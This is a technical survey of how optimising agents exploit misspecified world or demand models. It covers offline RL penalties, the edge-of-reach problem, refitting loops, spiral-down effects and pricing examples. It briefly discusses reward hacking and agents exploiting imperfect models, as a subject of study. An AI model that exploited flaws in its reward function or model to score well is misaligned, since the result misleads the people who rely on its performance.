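Each policy has one return in the real environment and another in the model. If the direction of steepest increase differs between these two returns at some policy, then a small change to the policy in some direction raises one return and lowers the other. The policies on either side of that point form a reversed pair. Avoiding such pairs requires the directions of steepest increase to agree everywhere in the set. But the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement in a small region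 extends to all policies, and the model is then equivalent to the real environment.

The result also holds when the search is restricted to all policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best, however small that distance, or to all nearly deterministic policies.

A finite list of policies, such as the shop's three fixed prices, is not an open set. In *reward hacking*, the error is in the reward function, not in the transitions. A 2022 theorem by Joar Skalse and colleagues shows that, apart from a degenerate case, every finite list of policies allows an imperfect reward function that treats some unequal policies as equal but never reverses the order of any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample showing that the same guarantee fails for transition models. It has two states and three policies, which take the rewarded action in both states, in one state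 and in neither. The policies rank in the same order whatever the transitions are, so all models are equivalent and none is imperfect in the required sense.

The counterexample disproves the general guarantee, but no model in it is exploitable. The paper's statement that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets" is therefore stronger than the example supports. If the policies in a finite set all have different returns, a model ranks them correctly whenever its value errors are all less than half the smallest gap between returns. This guarantee does not extend to open sets, because they contain policies with arbitrarily close returns.

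### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

A reversal between two almost equally good policies does almost no harm, so the paper also defines a weaker kind of safety that only rules out reversals larger than a margin m. A reversal counts if π is better than π′ by more than m in reality, but worse by more than m according to the model.

For that to happen, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2m, so at least one must exceed m. The tight version of the simulation lemma limits how large a value error can be. With rewards between 0 and 1, correct rewards in the model, and at most a share eₚ of the probability misplaced per step, no counted reversal is possible if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

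H = [ 1 + m + √( (1 − m)² + 4m/eₚ ) ] / 2

Suppose the designer accepts reversals of up to 1, the largest reward from a single step. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending the horizon to 101 steps requires reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.01%. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(m/eₚ), which gives limits of 10 and 100 steps here.

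Any longer horizon is unsafe for at least one model with the same error. In the worst case, the agent has two actions. One keeps it in a rewarding state forever, and the other carries a small risk of leaving that state permanently. The model swaps the effects of the two actions.

In other cases, the reversals can be much smaller than the bound allows. The paper compares four pairs of transition models with three states at γ = 0.9, where the largest possible value is 10. In the two exploitable pairs, the bound allows reversals of up to 8.8 and 8.5. The largest reversals among the policies compared were 0.66 and 4.35, even though the models differed by 81% and 64% of the probability in the state where they differed most. In another pair, the second model mixed the first with purely random transitions. The bound allowed a reversal of 5.6, but all the compared policies ranked in the same order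 under both models.

The exploitability theorems are therefore of little use for predicting how much performance will be lost by optimising against a particular model. They prove that a reversed pair exists, but not that the reversal is large or that an optimiser will find it. A model with an error of one part in a million can satisfy their conditions, as the shop's logit does, even though the loss would be too small for the shop to notice.

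### Penalties for uncertainty

Model exploitation is especially dangerous in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't collect more data before deployment. An agent that can still experiment may discover its mistake. For example, if the shop tries $80 and sells fewer coats than predicted, it can refit the model. An offline agent can't test its policy this way, so an overrated policy stays overrated throughout training.

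The classic remedy is to reduce the predicted reward wherever the model is unreliable. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train the agent in the model with the reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u(s, a) is an upper limit on the model's transition error for that state and action, and λ converts the error into lost return. If λ is large enough, the penalised return of every policy is at most its real return. The agent then maximises a lower bound, and an overestimate in the model can no longer lead it to expect more than it will get.

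The argument starts from the fact that a policy's return in the model differs from its real return by exactly the discounted sum, over the steps the policy takes in the model, of the error in the expected value of the next state. If u measures misplaced probability, this error is at most u R_max/(1 − γ) per step, as in the simulation lemma, so λ = γ R_max/(1 − γ) is enough.

Let U(π) be the discounted sum of the uncertainty that a policy π meets in the model. Yu and colleagues prove that the learned policy's real return is at least

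J(π) − 2λ U(π)

for every policy π. Suppose one policy is worth 100 but has a total penalty λU of 30, and another is worth 85 with a total penalty of 2. The first guarantees a return of at least 40 and the second at least 81, so the learned policy is worth at least 81. The data don't have to cover everything, only the states and actions of one good policy.

With the theoretical λ, the penalty is almost twice the largest possible reward when γ = 0.99 and the model misplaces 2% of the probability. In practice, Yu and colleagues let the user choose λ. They also replace u with the largest standard deviation predicted by any network in an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately on the same data. They acknowledge that this estimate comes with no guarantee.

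*MOReL* (2020) uses a hard cutoff between known and unknown states and actions instead of a gradual penalty. If the agent takes an unknown action, the model sends it to HALT, an artificial state that it can never leave and that has a reward of −κ. An action counts as unknown if the ensemble's predictions differ by more than a set threshold (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

Yu and colleagues tested their penalty on D4RL, a collection of datasets from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. Across 12 datasets, the same base method averaged 37 with the penalty and 24 without it. The penalised agent could still outperform its data on a new task. In one test, the data came from a four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the agent had to make it run at an angle of 30 degrees. The agent scored 2,531 with the penalty and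 14 without it, while the best run in the data scored 2,312.

Such penalties are still used. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) subtracts an uncertainty penalty when a simulated robot plans its next action, and measures uncertainty by how much several value functions disagree.

Penalising disagreement works less well for a misspecified structural model. Suppose the shop with the full warehouse fits 100 logit models, each to a different random half of its log. The log covers thousands of days at $60 and $100, so all 100 models predict close to a 62% chance of a sale at $80. With almost no disagreement, the penalty is close to zero and the shop still chooses $80. Disagreement can indicate that data are scarce, but not that all the models share the wrong functional form. Flexible networks would probably disagree more at $80, because the data at the other two prices constrain them less.

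### Failure with a perfect model

If model error were the only problem, a perfect model would solve it. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned transitions with the true ones and changing nothing else. All uncertainty penalties based on the transitions then become zero, so the methods that use them become the same algorithm. The table compares MOBILE, a leading method with such a penalty, to RAVL, the remedy the paper proposes. The dataset names describe the policies that produced the data.

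| Robot and dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Halfcheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
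| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The paper says that existing methods "completely fail" with the true model. That is fair for Walker2d and two of the three Hopper datasets, but the Halfcheetah scores mostly hold up.

The cause is that the simulated runs, or *rollouts*, are short. These methods start each rollout from a state in the data and stop after a few steps to keep prediction errors from compounding. Suppose the shop's log contains days with eight, nine or ten coats in stock, and each rollout lasts two days with at most one sale a day. A rollout can reach six coats only at the end of its last day. Six coats then appears as the next state in learning targets, but the agent never acts from it, so training never directly corrects the value of that state.

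If the initial value estimate for six coats is too high, the agent learns to treat selling down to six as very profitable. A neural network makes this worse, because raising its estimate for seven coats also tends to raise its estimate for six. The higher estimate then enters the next learning target, and the estimates can grow without limit. Sims and colleagues call states like having six coats *edge-of-reach* states.

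They tested this explanation in a small two-dimensional world with the true transitions. When rollouts lasted 10 steps instead of the full episode's 30, the values exploded and the policy collapsed. Inserting the correct values only at the edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states during training, fixed the problem completely. On D4RL with a learned model, the rewards inside the rollouts stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true ones. The exploding values would have required rewards of around 100 million, so the agent can't have been exploiting false rewards.

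RAVL trains several Q-functions and uses the lowest of their estimates in the learning target, instead of penalising uncertain transitions. The estimates tend to differ for states whose values training has never corrected, so the lowest one is conservative there. With learned models, RAVL largely matches the performance of the best earlier methods.

Sims and colleagues conclude that penalties for model error often worked for an unintended reason. Edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, where transitions are uncertain, so the penalties discouraged the agent from visiting them. They note that models for the D4RL robots are very accurate. Model error could matter much more for a misspecified demand curve, and it can occur together with the edge-of-reach problem. A collapse in offline training therefore doesn't by itself show that the agent has exploited its model.

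### Long rollouts without a penalty

If short rollouts cause overestimation, longer ones might reduce it. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with an argument against penalties.

In the motivating example, an agent chooses between two options 100 times. The data contain only the first option, which gives a reward of 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise. With a large enough penalty on uncertainty, the agent always picks the first option, even if the second gives a reward much more often. Without a penalty, the agent can train across many plausible rewards for the second option and learn to try it briefly before settling on one of the two. Trying it loses a little reward if the second option is worse but gains a lot if it is much better.

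For larger problems, Ni and colleagues train an ensemble of 100 networks and treat each as a possible version of the environment. Each rollout uses a single network throughout. The policy's actions depend on what has happened so far, so it can learn to identify which kind of environment it is in and adapt after deployment.

The length of the rollout matters because of how the learning target combines predicted rewards with a final value estimate. For a rollout of H steps, the target is

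r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹ r_H + γᴴ Q

At γ = 0.99, the final Q estimate has a weight of 95% after 5 steps but only 8% after 256, so an inflated Q distorts the target much less in the longer rollout. However, the target then depends more on the model's predicted rewards, so errors in the simulated path matter more.

The method, NEUBAY, stops a rollout when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. It also normalises the signals inside each network, which limits how far a single prediction can move the state. In most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. The stopping rule is a form of caution, even though NEUBAY does not penalise uncertainty in the reward.

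| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

For Adroit, where a robot arm handles objects, and AntMaze, where a robot navigates a maze, the comparison is with the best competing model-based method. Ni and colleagues describe their method as competitive overall, which fits the first benchmark much better than the last. Their method set new records on 7 of the 33 datasets, but only three of the improvements were statistically significant.

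Long rollouts were essential. On D4RL locomotion, stopping rollouts at the level of disagreement that 10% of the data exceed lowered the average score from 80.1 to 22.5, and the Q-values were again far too high. Small penalties made little difference to the average, which was 79.8 and 80.4 for two settings, but the largest penalty lowered it to 57.4. The effect of the penalty varied widely between datasets. A penalty raised the score on one Hopper dataset from 54 to 106, whereas even the smallest penalty was harmful in the mazes.

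The method was among the best on 5 of the 11 datasets from poor policies, 5 of the 7 with better policies and moderate coverage, and only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage. This suggests that penalties are still useful when the data come from a decent policy that always does much the same thing, as is common in company records.

Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing the resulting policies in the true environment. This is common practice on these benchmarks, and the rival methods had the same advantage. But someone with only logged data couldn't tune this way, so the scores are probably better than they could expect.

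### Repairing the model with human judgements

Penalties keep the agent away from regions where the model is inaccurate, but one can also try to correct the model there. Collecting new data in those regions may be expensive or dangerous, but people can often see that a simulated event is impossible, such as a robot passing through a wall. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes using such judgements to train the model.

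A person sees two simulated segments and picks the more realistic one. Let ℓ(A) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the transitions in segment A. The method assumes that the person prefers A to B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

and adjusts the model to make the actual choices as likely as possible. Each choice therefore raises the probability of the more realistic transitions relative to the others.

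People judging simulated trajectories must be asked how realistic they are, not how successful. Suppose one simulated route through a maze takes seven steps and another takes three by cutting through a wall. Someone judging success may prefer the shorter route and so reinforce the model's error, while someone judging realism will reject that route.

Choosing the segments at random wastes many questions on transitions that the model already predicts well. In small puzzles, random selection needed about a million answers to reach an error comparable to training on 1,000 observed transitions. RENEW starts more of its simulations from states where an ensemble's predictions disagree. With 1,600 answers in a 10-by-10 maze, it raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while random questions raised it to 93.2%. In a 20-by-20 maze, its advantage over random questions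 was less than two percentage points. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, RENEW improved the pretrained model, while random questions made it worse.

In these experiments, a program that knew the true transitions gave all the answers, without the mistakes or doubts of human judges. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also did not measure the return of a policy trained in the repaired model, only prediction error and uncertainty. A model can be accurate on average and still rank the wrong policy first, as the shop's log shows, so whether the repair prevents exploitation is still untested.

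The approach would be hard to use for demand models. People can see that a robot shouldn't pass through a wall, but they can't tell from one customer buying a coat at $80 whether the true chance of a sale is 40% or 62%. Even if every answer were correct, a logit could not fit the bargain hunters.

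## Refitting a model of the wrong form

The shop with the full warehouse moved to $80 because its logit model overestimated sales there. Suppose it refits the model every evening, starting from a log of 1,000 days at $60 and 1,000 days at $100. Each day at $80 lowers the fitted curve slightly. After about 500 days, the predicted chance of a sale at $80 has fallen only from 62% to 57%, but the model now ranks $60 first, so the shop returns to $60, its best price.

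The refitted logit still has the wrong form. Refitting helped because the mistake produced data at the price where the model was wrong. In other problems, the same feedback makes decisions worse with every refit.

### What a wrong model converges to

If a model family contains the truth, the fit approaches the truth as the data grow. Otherwise, it approaches the member of the family that is closest to the truth. For a model fitted by maximum likelihood, the measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average of

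ln (true probability / model probability)

over the outcomes that really occur. If a coat has a 40% chance of selling, the divergence is 0.011 for a model that predicts 33% and 0.039 for one that predicts 54%.

An agent takes several different actions, so the overall measure is a weighted average. In the version that Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, use for agents who learn from their own decisions, it is

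K(θ) = Σ w(a) KL(a, θ)

where KL(a, θ) is the divergence for the outcomes of action a and w(a) is how often the agent takes that action. Each observation shifts the odds between two parameter settings according to how probable each had made the outcome. After n observations, the odds against the worse setting are roughly exp(n × the difference in K). Even a difference of 0.01 gives odds of about 22,000 to one after 1,000 observations.

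The weights explain why the shop's logit predicted a 33% chance of a sale at $100 when fitted to all three prices, but only 10% when fitted to $60 and $80. Which logit fits best depends on the mix of prices in the data.

That mix never changes for a model fitted once to a fixed log, but an agent that refits on its own data changes the mix whenever it changes its policy. Refitting to the new mix changes the model, which leads to another policy.

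### Finding the best price with a straight line

Suppose a seller's expected sales at price p are exp(−p). Expected revenue is highest at a price of 1, where it is 0.368. The seller doesn't know the demand curve and models it as a straight line.

The seller currently charges 2 and tries small variations around that price. Expected sales at 2 are 0.135 and fall by 0.135 per unit of price, so the fitted line is 0.135 × (3 − p), where p is the price. The revenue predicted by this line is highest at a price of 1.5. When the seller moves to 1.5, its actual expected revenue is 0.335, or 91% of the maximum. If it stops refitting there, its expected revenue stays 9% below the maximum.

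Suppose it instead discards the old data, tries small variations around 1.5 and fits a new line. That line recommends 1.25, the next one 1.125, and so on:

| Price | Revenue | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.271 | 74% |
| 1.5 | 0.335 | 91% |
| 1.25 | 0.358 | 97% |
| 1.125 | 0.365 | 99.3% |
| 1.0625 | 0.367 | 99.8% |

The distance to the best price halves with each refit, even though the model never describes demand well. The line fitted around the best price predicts no sales at a price of 2, where true sales are 0.135. To choose between neighbouring prices, though, the seller only needs to know current sales and how fast they change with price, and a line fitted to nearby prices gets both right.

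Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, prove that this works for a wide class of demand curves. Write q(p) for true demand, R(p) for true revenue and a prime for a slope. Without noise, each round of fitting and optimising moves the price approximately to

p + R′(p) / (2 |q′(p)|)

So the seller moves the price in the direction that increases true revenue, even though it calculates with the wrong curve. The price can stop changing only where R′(p) is zero, which is the condition for the true optimum.

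The theorem needs several conditions. Demand must be stable over time and fall smoothly as the price rises, with a single revenue-maximising price inside the allowed range. The curve must not bend too sharply, which Besbes and Zeevi express as

q |q″| / (2 q′²) < 1 at every allowed price

The left side is 0 for a straight line and ½ for an exponential curve, which is why the error halved each time in the example. A logit satisfies the condition if the chance of a sale stays below 75%. The coat shop's original customers do not satisfy it at $60, where 80% of them buy. Prices may still converge when the condition fails.

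With random demand, the seller also needs enough data to estimate the slope. In the policy that Besbes and Zeevi analyse, the seller charges two nearby prices for equal numbers of periods, fits a line to that batch alone and moves to the line's best price. The gap between the two prices must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that the difference in sales can still be distinguished from noise. With suitable batches, the total loss over T periods is at most a constant times (log T)²√T, so the average loss per period goes to zero. Even if demand were linear, no policy could guarantee a total loss that grows more slowly than √T.

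Besbes and Zeevi also simulated a version that keeps all past data, on 500 random demand curves of each type. At the lower of two noise levels, it earned 91% to 95% of the best possible revenue over 1,000 periods when demand was linear, depending on the size of the price tests, and 92% to 97% when demand was exponential or logit. At the higher noise level, the worst logit result was 80%.

The coat shop with bargain hunters can't rely on this theorem. The shop earns less at $80 than at either $60 or $100, so if it started at $100 and tested only nearby prices, it would never find out that it could earn more at $60.

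### One parameter too few, or too much old data

The straight line worked because it had two adjustable parameters, the intercept and the slope. Suppose the seller fixes the intercept at 1, the true demand at a price of zero, and estimates only the slope. With demand exp(−p), the price then settles at 0.69 and the seller permanently loses 6% of its revenue. The line passes exactly through the observed sales at every step, but the fixed intercept prevents its slope from matching the slope of true demand at that price.

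Besbes and Zeevi show that for other demand curves, the one-parameter model never settles and the price keeps swinging. This happens if sales respond strongly enough to price changes at the only price where it could settle. The mismatch between model and demand causes all of the movement, but a seller may conclude that the market keeps changing, even though the customers are the same throughout.

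Cho and Libgober (2022), in *Learning Underspecified Models*, prove that a seller needs a model with at least two parameters to learn the best price across a broad class of demand curves. They also show that repeatedly estimating a straight line, which has two parameters, is enough for that class, so a seller who only wants the best price gains little from a more complicated model.

Old data can cause a similar problem. In one simulation by Besbes and Zeevi, demand was exp(−0.5p) and the best price was 2. When the seller fitted each line to only the latest batch, the starting price eventually had no effect. When the seller used all the data and started at 4.5, the most common price after 10,000 periods was 2.75, which earns about 5% less than the best price, because the early data at high prices still affected the slope. But using all the data also made the price much less variable. Besbes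 and Zeevi use only the latest batch in their proofs mainly because that is easier to analyse.

### The spiral-down effect

Airlines sell both cheap and full-fare tickets for the same type of seat. The number of seats they hold back for full-fare travellers is called the *protection level*. An airline can set this level by applying a standard formula, Littlewood's rule, to a forecast of full-fare demand, then updating the forecast after each flight. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses how this process can lower revenue over time.

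The forecast treats full-fare demand as fixed, but many travellers would pay the full fare only if no cheaper ticket were available. Suppose a plane has 100 seats and 80 people want to fly. Of these, 20 always buy full-fare tickets at $100, and 60 buy a $70 ticket if they can get one and otherwise pay $100. The two groups arrive evenly mixed. The airline protects as many seats for full-fare passengers as it sold at full fare on the previous flight, which is the number Littlewood's rule gives if demand is certain.

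1. On the first flight, the airline protects all 100 seats. Everyone pays the full fare, and revenue is $8,000, the best possible.
2. The airline now forecasts 80 full-fare sales, protects 80 seats and offers 20 cheap ones. Among the first 20 customers, 15 buy cheap tickets and 5 pay the full fare. The other 60 have to pay the full fare too, so the airline sells 65 full-fare tickets.
3. It therefore protects 65 seats on the third flight. More flexible customers get cheap tickets, and full-fare sales fall to 54.
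4. The next flight sells 45 full-fare tickets, and the number keeps falling until it reaches 20.

At that point, all the flexible customers buy cheap tickets and revenue is $6,200. The airline forecasts 20 full-fare sales and gets 20, so it sees no sign in its records that the forecast is wrong.

Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) give an example with random demand in a conference paper of the same title. The plane again has 100 seats, and the fares are 1 and 0.7. On average, 50 customers want only cheap tickets, 50 are flexible and 50 want only full-fare tickets, and they arrive in that order. The best protection level is 95, but the airline's model, which has no flexible customers, gives 70. When the airline updated the protection level from its full-fare sales, the level fell to the worst possible value in all ten simulated histories shown.

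If exactly 50 customers of each type turn up, revenue is 98.5 at the best protection level, 91 at the level the original model recommends, and 70 if the airline protects no seats. Keeping the wrong model frozen would have lost about 8% of the best revenue, while updating it lost about 29%. In the exponential example, by contrast, freezing the model was the worse choice.

The straight-line model includes the effect of the seller's decision on sales, so local data can correct its estimate of that effect. The airline's forecast omits the effect of cheap seats on full-fare sales, and no estimate of the demand distribution can correct that omission.

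### When prices follow demand

Including the decision in the model isn't enough if the estimate of its effect is biased. Suppose that at price p, in dollars, a shop sells 100 − p/2 coats on cold days and 80 − p/2 on mild days. Its manager knows this and charges the best price for each, $100 on cold days and $80 on mild ones. The shop sells 50 coats at $100 and 40 at $80. A model that ignores the weather would estimate that raising the price by $1 increases sales by half a coat, when it actually reduces them by half a coat.

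Recording the weather may not solve the problem. Nambiar, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2019), in *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification*, study a seller who observes features such as season or product type and includes them in its model. True demand is

q = bp + f(x) + noise

where x stands for the features and f can be any bounded function. The seller assumes instead that the features have a straight-line effect. Whatever the line misses becomes part of the model's error. The seller also uses the features to set the price, so price and error are correlated. Economists call this *price endogeneity*, and it biases the estimate of b under ordinary regression, even with unlimited data. The seller can't check for the correlation directly, because it never observes the error.

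The remedy is to add a small random change to each price. In the coat example, suppose the manager tosses a coin every morning and adds or subtracts $4. On cold days, the shop sells 48 coats at $104 and 52 at $96. On mild days, it sells 38 at $84 and 42 at $76. The coin toss is unrelated to the weather, so comparing sales after heads and tails gives the correct effect, half a coat fewer for each extra dollar.

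Nambiar and colleagues turn this into an algorithm with four steps per period:

1. Calculate the best price from the current model and today's features.
2. Add or subtract a fixed amount at random.
3. Estimate b by comparing sales with the random changes alone, not with the full prices.
4. Keep that b and fit the intercept and the effects of the features by ordinary regression.

The random change is divided by the fourth root of the number of periods, so one that starts at $10 is $1 after 10,000 periods. Besbes and Zeevi's method of comparing two prices under the same demand curve wouldn't work here, because the features change before the seller can try a second price.

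The total loss grows with √T only when measured against the best linear model. Measured against the true optimum, any pricing policy based on linear models can lose a constant amount per period, because the best price may depend on the features in a way that no linear model can express. Random price changes remove the bias in the estimated slope but do not remove this constant loss.

In a simulation, Nambiar and colleagues varied the strength of the endogeneity. With random price changes, the estimate of b was always between −0.90 and −0.94. Ordinary regression gave −0.50 when endogeneity was strong and −0.86 when it was weakest. In the weakest case, ordinary regression lost less revenue than the method with random price changes, because it uses the data more efficiently when there is little bias to correct.

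They also built a demand model from three years of sales at a chain of department stores and used it to simulate customers. In these simulations, their algorithm earned 8% to 20% more on average than algorithms that ignored endogeneity. However, the true effect of price in the simulations was linear, as the algorithm assumes.

### Where the loop can stop

The airline with 20 protected seats had reached a resting point. Its policy was the best one according to its forecast, and the forecast fitted the sales that the policy produced. Esponda and Pouzo call such a point a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*. In a problem with a single agent, it has two conditions:

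- The agent's policy is optimal for some belief about the model's parameters.
- That belief includes only parameter settings that minimise K(θ), with the weights that the policy itself produces.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of agents who learn by Bayes' rule converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which each agent acts optimally under whichever of its candidate models best fits the data that the equilibrium behaviour generates. They do not prove that behaviour converges. If the model is correct and the data identify it, the equilibrium is ordinary optimal behaviour. Otherwise, it can be much worse than the best policy.

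Actions that the agent never takes have zero weight in K(θ), so the data don't directly constrain its beliefs about them. In the exponential example, suppose the seller always charges 2. The line 0.271 − 0.068p correctly predicts sales of 0.135 at that price and implies that the best price is 2. The seller can therefore stay there indefinitely, earning 74% of the maximum. The same construction works at any other price. Testing small price changes rules out all of these false resting points, leaving only the true optimum.

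In some problems, refitting never settles on a single price. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10, and average demand is 34 at the lower price and 2 at the higher. The monopolist believes that demand is a line with an intercept between 33 and 40 and a slope between −3 and −3.5. The true slope between the two prices is −4, so no line it considers possible fits demand at both prices.

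If the monopolist always charges 2, the best-fitting demand line is 40 − 3p. This line predicts a revenue of 100 at a price of 10, against 68 at a price of 2, so the monopolist wants to switch. If it always charges 10, every line that fits predicts more revenue at 2, so it wants to switch back. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 35 times out of 36 and 10 the other time. The best-fitting line then predicts the same revenue, about 67, at both prices. True revenue at 10 is only 20, so the monopolist earns about 2% less on average than if it always charged 2.

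Refitting a wrong model can also settle on the right choice. Suppose a worker faces a tax whose rate rises with income but believes that the rate is constant. If the model has one parameter, a rate that applies to all income, the worker learns the average tax rate. This is lower than the rate on an extra dollar, so the worker works too much. If the model is a straight line with a free intercept, the second parameter lets it match the local slope, as with pricing. The worker then learns the correct average rate on an extra dollar and chooses the right amount of work, at least if income shocks are normally distributed.

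### Locking in or cycling for ever

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) shows that whether an agent that keeps experimenting eventually escapes a bad resting point depends on how its model is wrong. The paper studies *Thompson sampling*, a popular method that keeps a probability for each candidate model. In every period, it draws one model at random according to these probabilities and takes the action that is best under that model.

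A seller choosing between two models that recommend different prices ends up using the one that fits better at both prices, if there is one. If each model fits better at the price it recommends, using either one produces data that favor it, so the seller stays with one model permanently, and which one depends on early chance. If each model fits better at the price the other recommends, the seller can't settle on either.

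Dai and colleagues apply this to a monopolist who is wrong about how strongly customers react to price. To illustrate their result, suppose true demand at price p is 15 − p, but the seller believes that raising the price by a dollar loses two sales, and its candidate models are 24 − 2p and 16 − 2p. The best price is 6 under the first model and 4 under the second.

At a price of 6, true demand is 9. The model that recommends 6 predicts 12, and the model that recommends 4 predicts 4. At a price of 4, true demand is 11, and the same models predict 16 and 8. Each model is more accurate than the other at the price it recommends, so the seller keeps charging whichever price it settles on. If chance early on leads it to 4, it earns 44 per period for ever, when a price of 6 would have earned 54.

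Now suppose true demand is 15 − 2p, but the seller believes that each extra dollar reduces sales by only one. Its two models are 12 − p and 8 − p, for which the best prices are again 6 and 4. When the seller charges 6, true demand is 3. The second model's prediction of 2 is closer than the first model's 6, so the seller switches to the second model and lowers the price to 4. True demand is then 7, which is closer to the first model's prediction of 8 than to the second's 4, so the seller switches back and raises the price to 6. This cycle repeats. The seller earns 28 at a price of 4 and 18 at a price of 6, so it loses 10 each time it returns to 6.

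The seller's probabilities never converge to fixed values, but their distribution converges in the long run. Dai and colleagues place this outcome outside the Berk–Nash framework because neither the beliefs nor the actions converge. As with the one-parameter line, prices keep changing even though demand is stable.

The cycle also depends on the seller having only two models. If the seller in the last example could choose any intercept and always charged the best price for its current estimate, it would settle on a price of 5 and earn 25 per period. Dai and colleagues find that the conditions for cycling among all the models become harder to meet as the number of models grows, so they expect the agent to drop most of them.

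### Rivals missing from the model

So far, the wrong model has cost the seller money, but when several sellers compete, it can cost customers instead. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies firms that each fit a straight line to their own prices and sales and ignore what their rivals charge.

Suppose two firms have no costs and each sells

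q = 100 − 3 × own price + rival's price

If each firm responds optimally to the other, both charge 20, the Nash price, and earn 1,200. If they colluded, both would charge 25 and earn 1,250.

Suppose the two firms' prices happen to rise and fall together. When a firm raises its price by 1, its rival does the same, so the firm loses only two sales instead of three. Its data fit the line 100 − 2p exactly, and the best price on that line is 25. Both firms then charge 25, the collusive price, without communicating, making threats or knowing that the other exists.

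Such correlation can arise by itself. In Baek and colleagues' model, each firm begins with a period of independent random prices. If all firms start with similar average prices on the same side of the Nash price, they all move their prices in the same direction after fitting their first lines. This correlates their prices, which biases the next fits. Baek and colleagues prove that the correlation persists. Prices then end up above the Nash price. With two firms, at least a quarter of all possible combinations of starting averages lead to this outcome.

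Suppose all firms start with the same average price. In the limit of very small initial variations and unlimited time, firms that start below the Nash price or above the collusive price end at the collusive price, and those that start between the two stay where they are. In the example, firms that start at 15 end at 25, and firms that start at 22 stay there.

Cooper and others had already shown in 2015 that prices below, at or above the Nash price can all persist under this kind of learning. Baek and colleagues explain which of these prices firms reach from natural starting conditions. They also simulated the rental market in Greater Boston with different kinds of flats, varied tenants and logit demand. Prices again rose above the competitive level for a wide range of starting conditions, and they rose most when landlords experimented with similar rents that were all above or all below that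 level.

The starting phase matters because the firms stop experimenting after it. Baek and colleagues cite two other 2026 papers in which firms keep making small random price changes, and prices converge to the Nash price if those changes are independent across firms. Independent changes let each firm separate the effect of its own price on its sales from the effect of its rival's price, just as the coin toss separated the effect of the coat price from the effect of the weather.

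## Fitting on data from elsewhere

An agent that fits its model to a fixed dataset cannot correct the model even at the prices it charges, because it never refits the model on its own data.

Suppose a model of a shop's daily coat sales is off by 1 coat on 1% of the days in the shop's log and exact on the rest. Its mean squared error on the log is only 0.01. If the shop's new policy is to always charge the price it charged on those 1% of days, the model's mean squared error under that policy is 1.

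The *density ratio* measures the change for each state and action. It is the share of time that the new policy spends there divided by the share in the log. For the rare price, it is 100% / 1% = 100. If C is the largest ratio, a model's mean squared error under the new policy is at most C times its mean squared error on the log.

### Why least squares can pick the worse model

Suppose the shop chooses between two models of sales. One is off by 0.1 coats at every price. The other is off by 0.99 coats at the rare price and exact elsewhere.

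| Model | Squared error on the log | Squared error under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Off by 0.1 everywhere | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| Off by 0.99 on 1% of days | 0.0098 | 0.98 |

Least squares picks the second model, and more data only makes that choice more certain. Amortila and colleagues prove more generally that even if the best model in the family is within ε of the truth at every input, the squared error of the least-squares fit under the new policy can come arbitrarily close to Cε². They call this *misspecification amplification*.

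This problem requires both a distribution shift and a misspecified model family. Without a shift, C is 1 and the error stays at ε² or below, and if the model family is correct, ε is 0. C also multiplies the estimation error, as if the shop had only a hundredth of its data, but that error still shrinks as the log grows.

The usual remedy is to weight each observation by its density ratio, so that the fit concentrates on the inputs the policy will visit. This requires knowing which inputs those are, but in offline learning the model is fitted before the policy is chosen.

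### Comparing models only where they disagree

*Disagreement-based regression*, which Amortila and colleagues propose, needs no information about the new policy. It compares each candidate f with every other candidate g, using only the inputs where their predictions differ by at least a threshold τ. It then picks the f that minimises

max over g of the average of W(x) [ (f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)² ]

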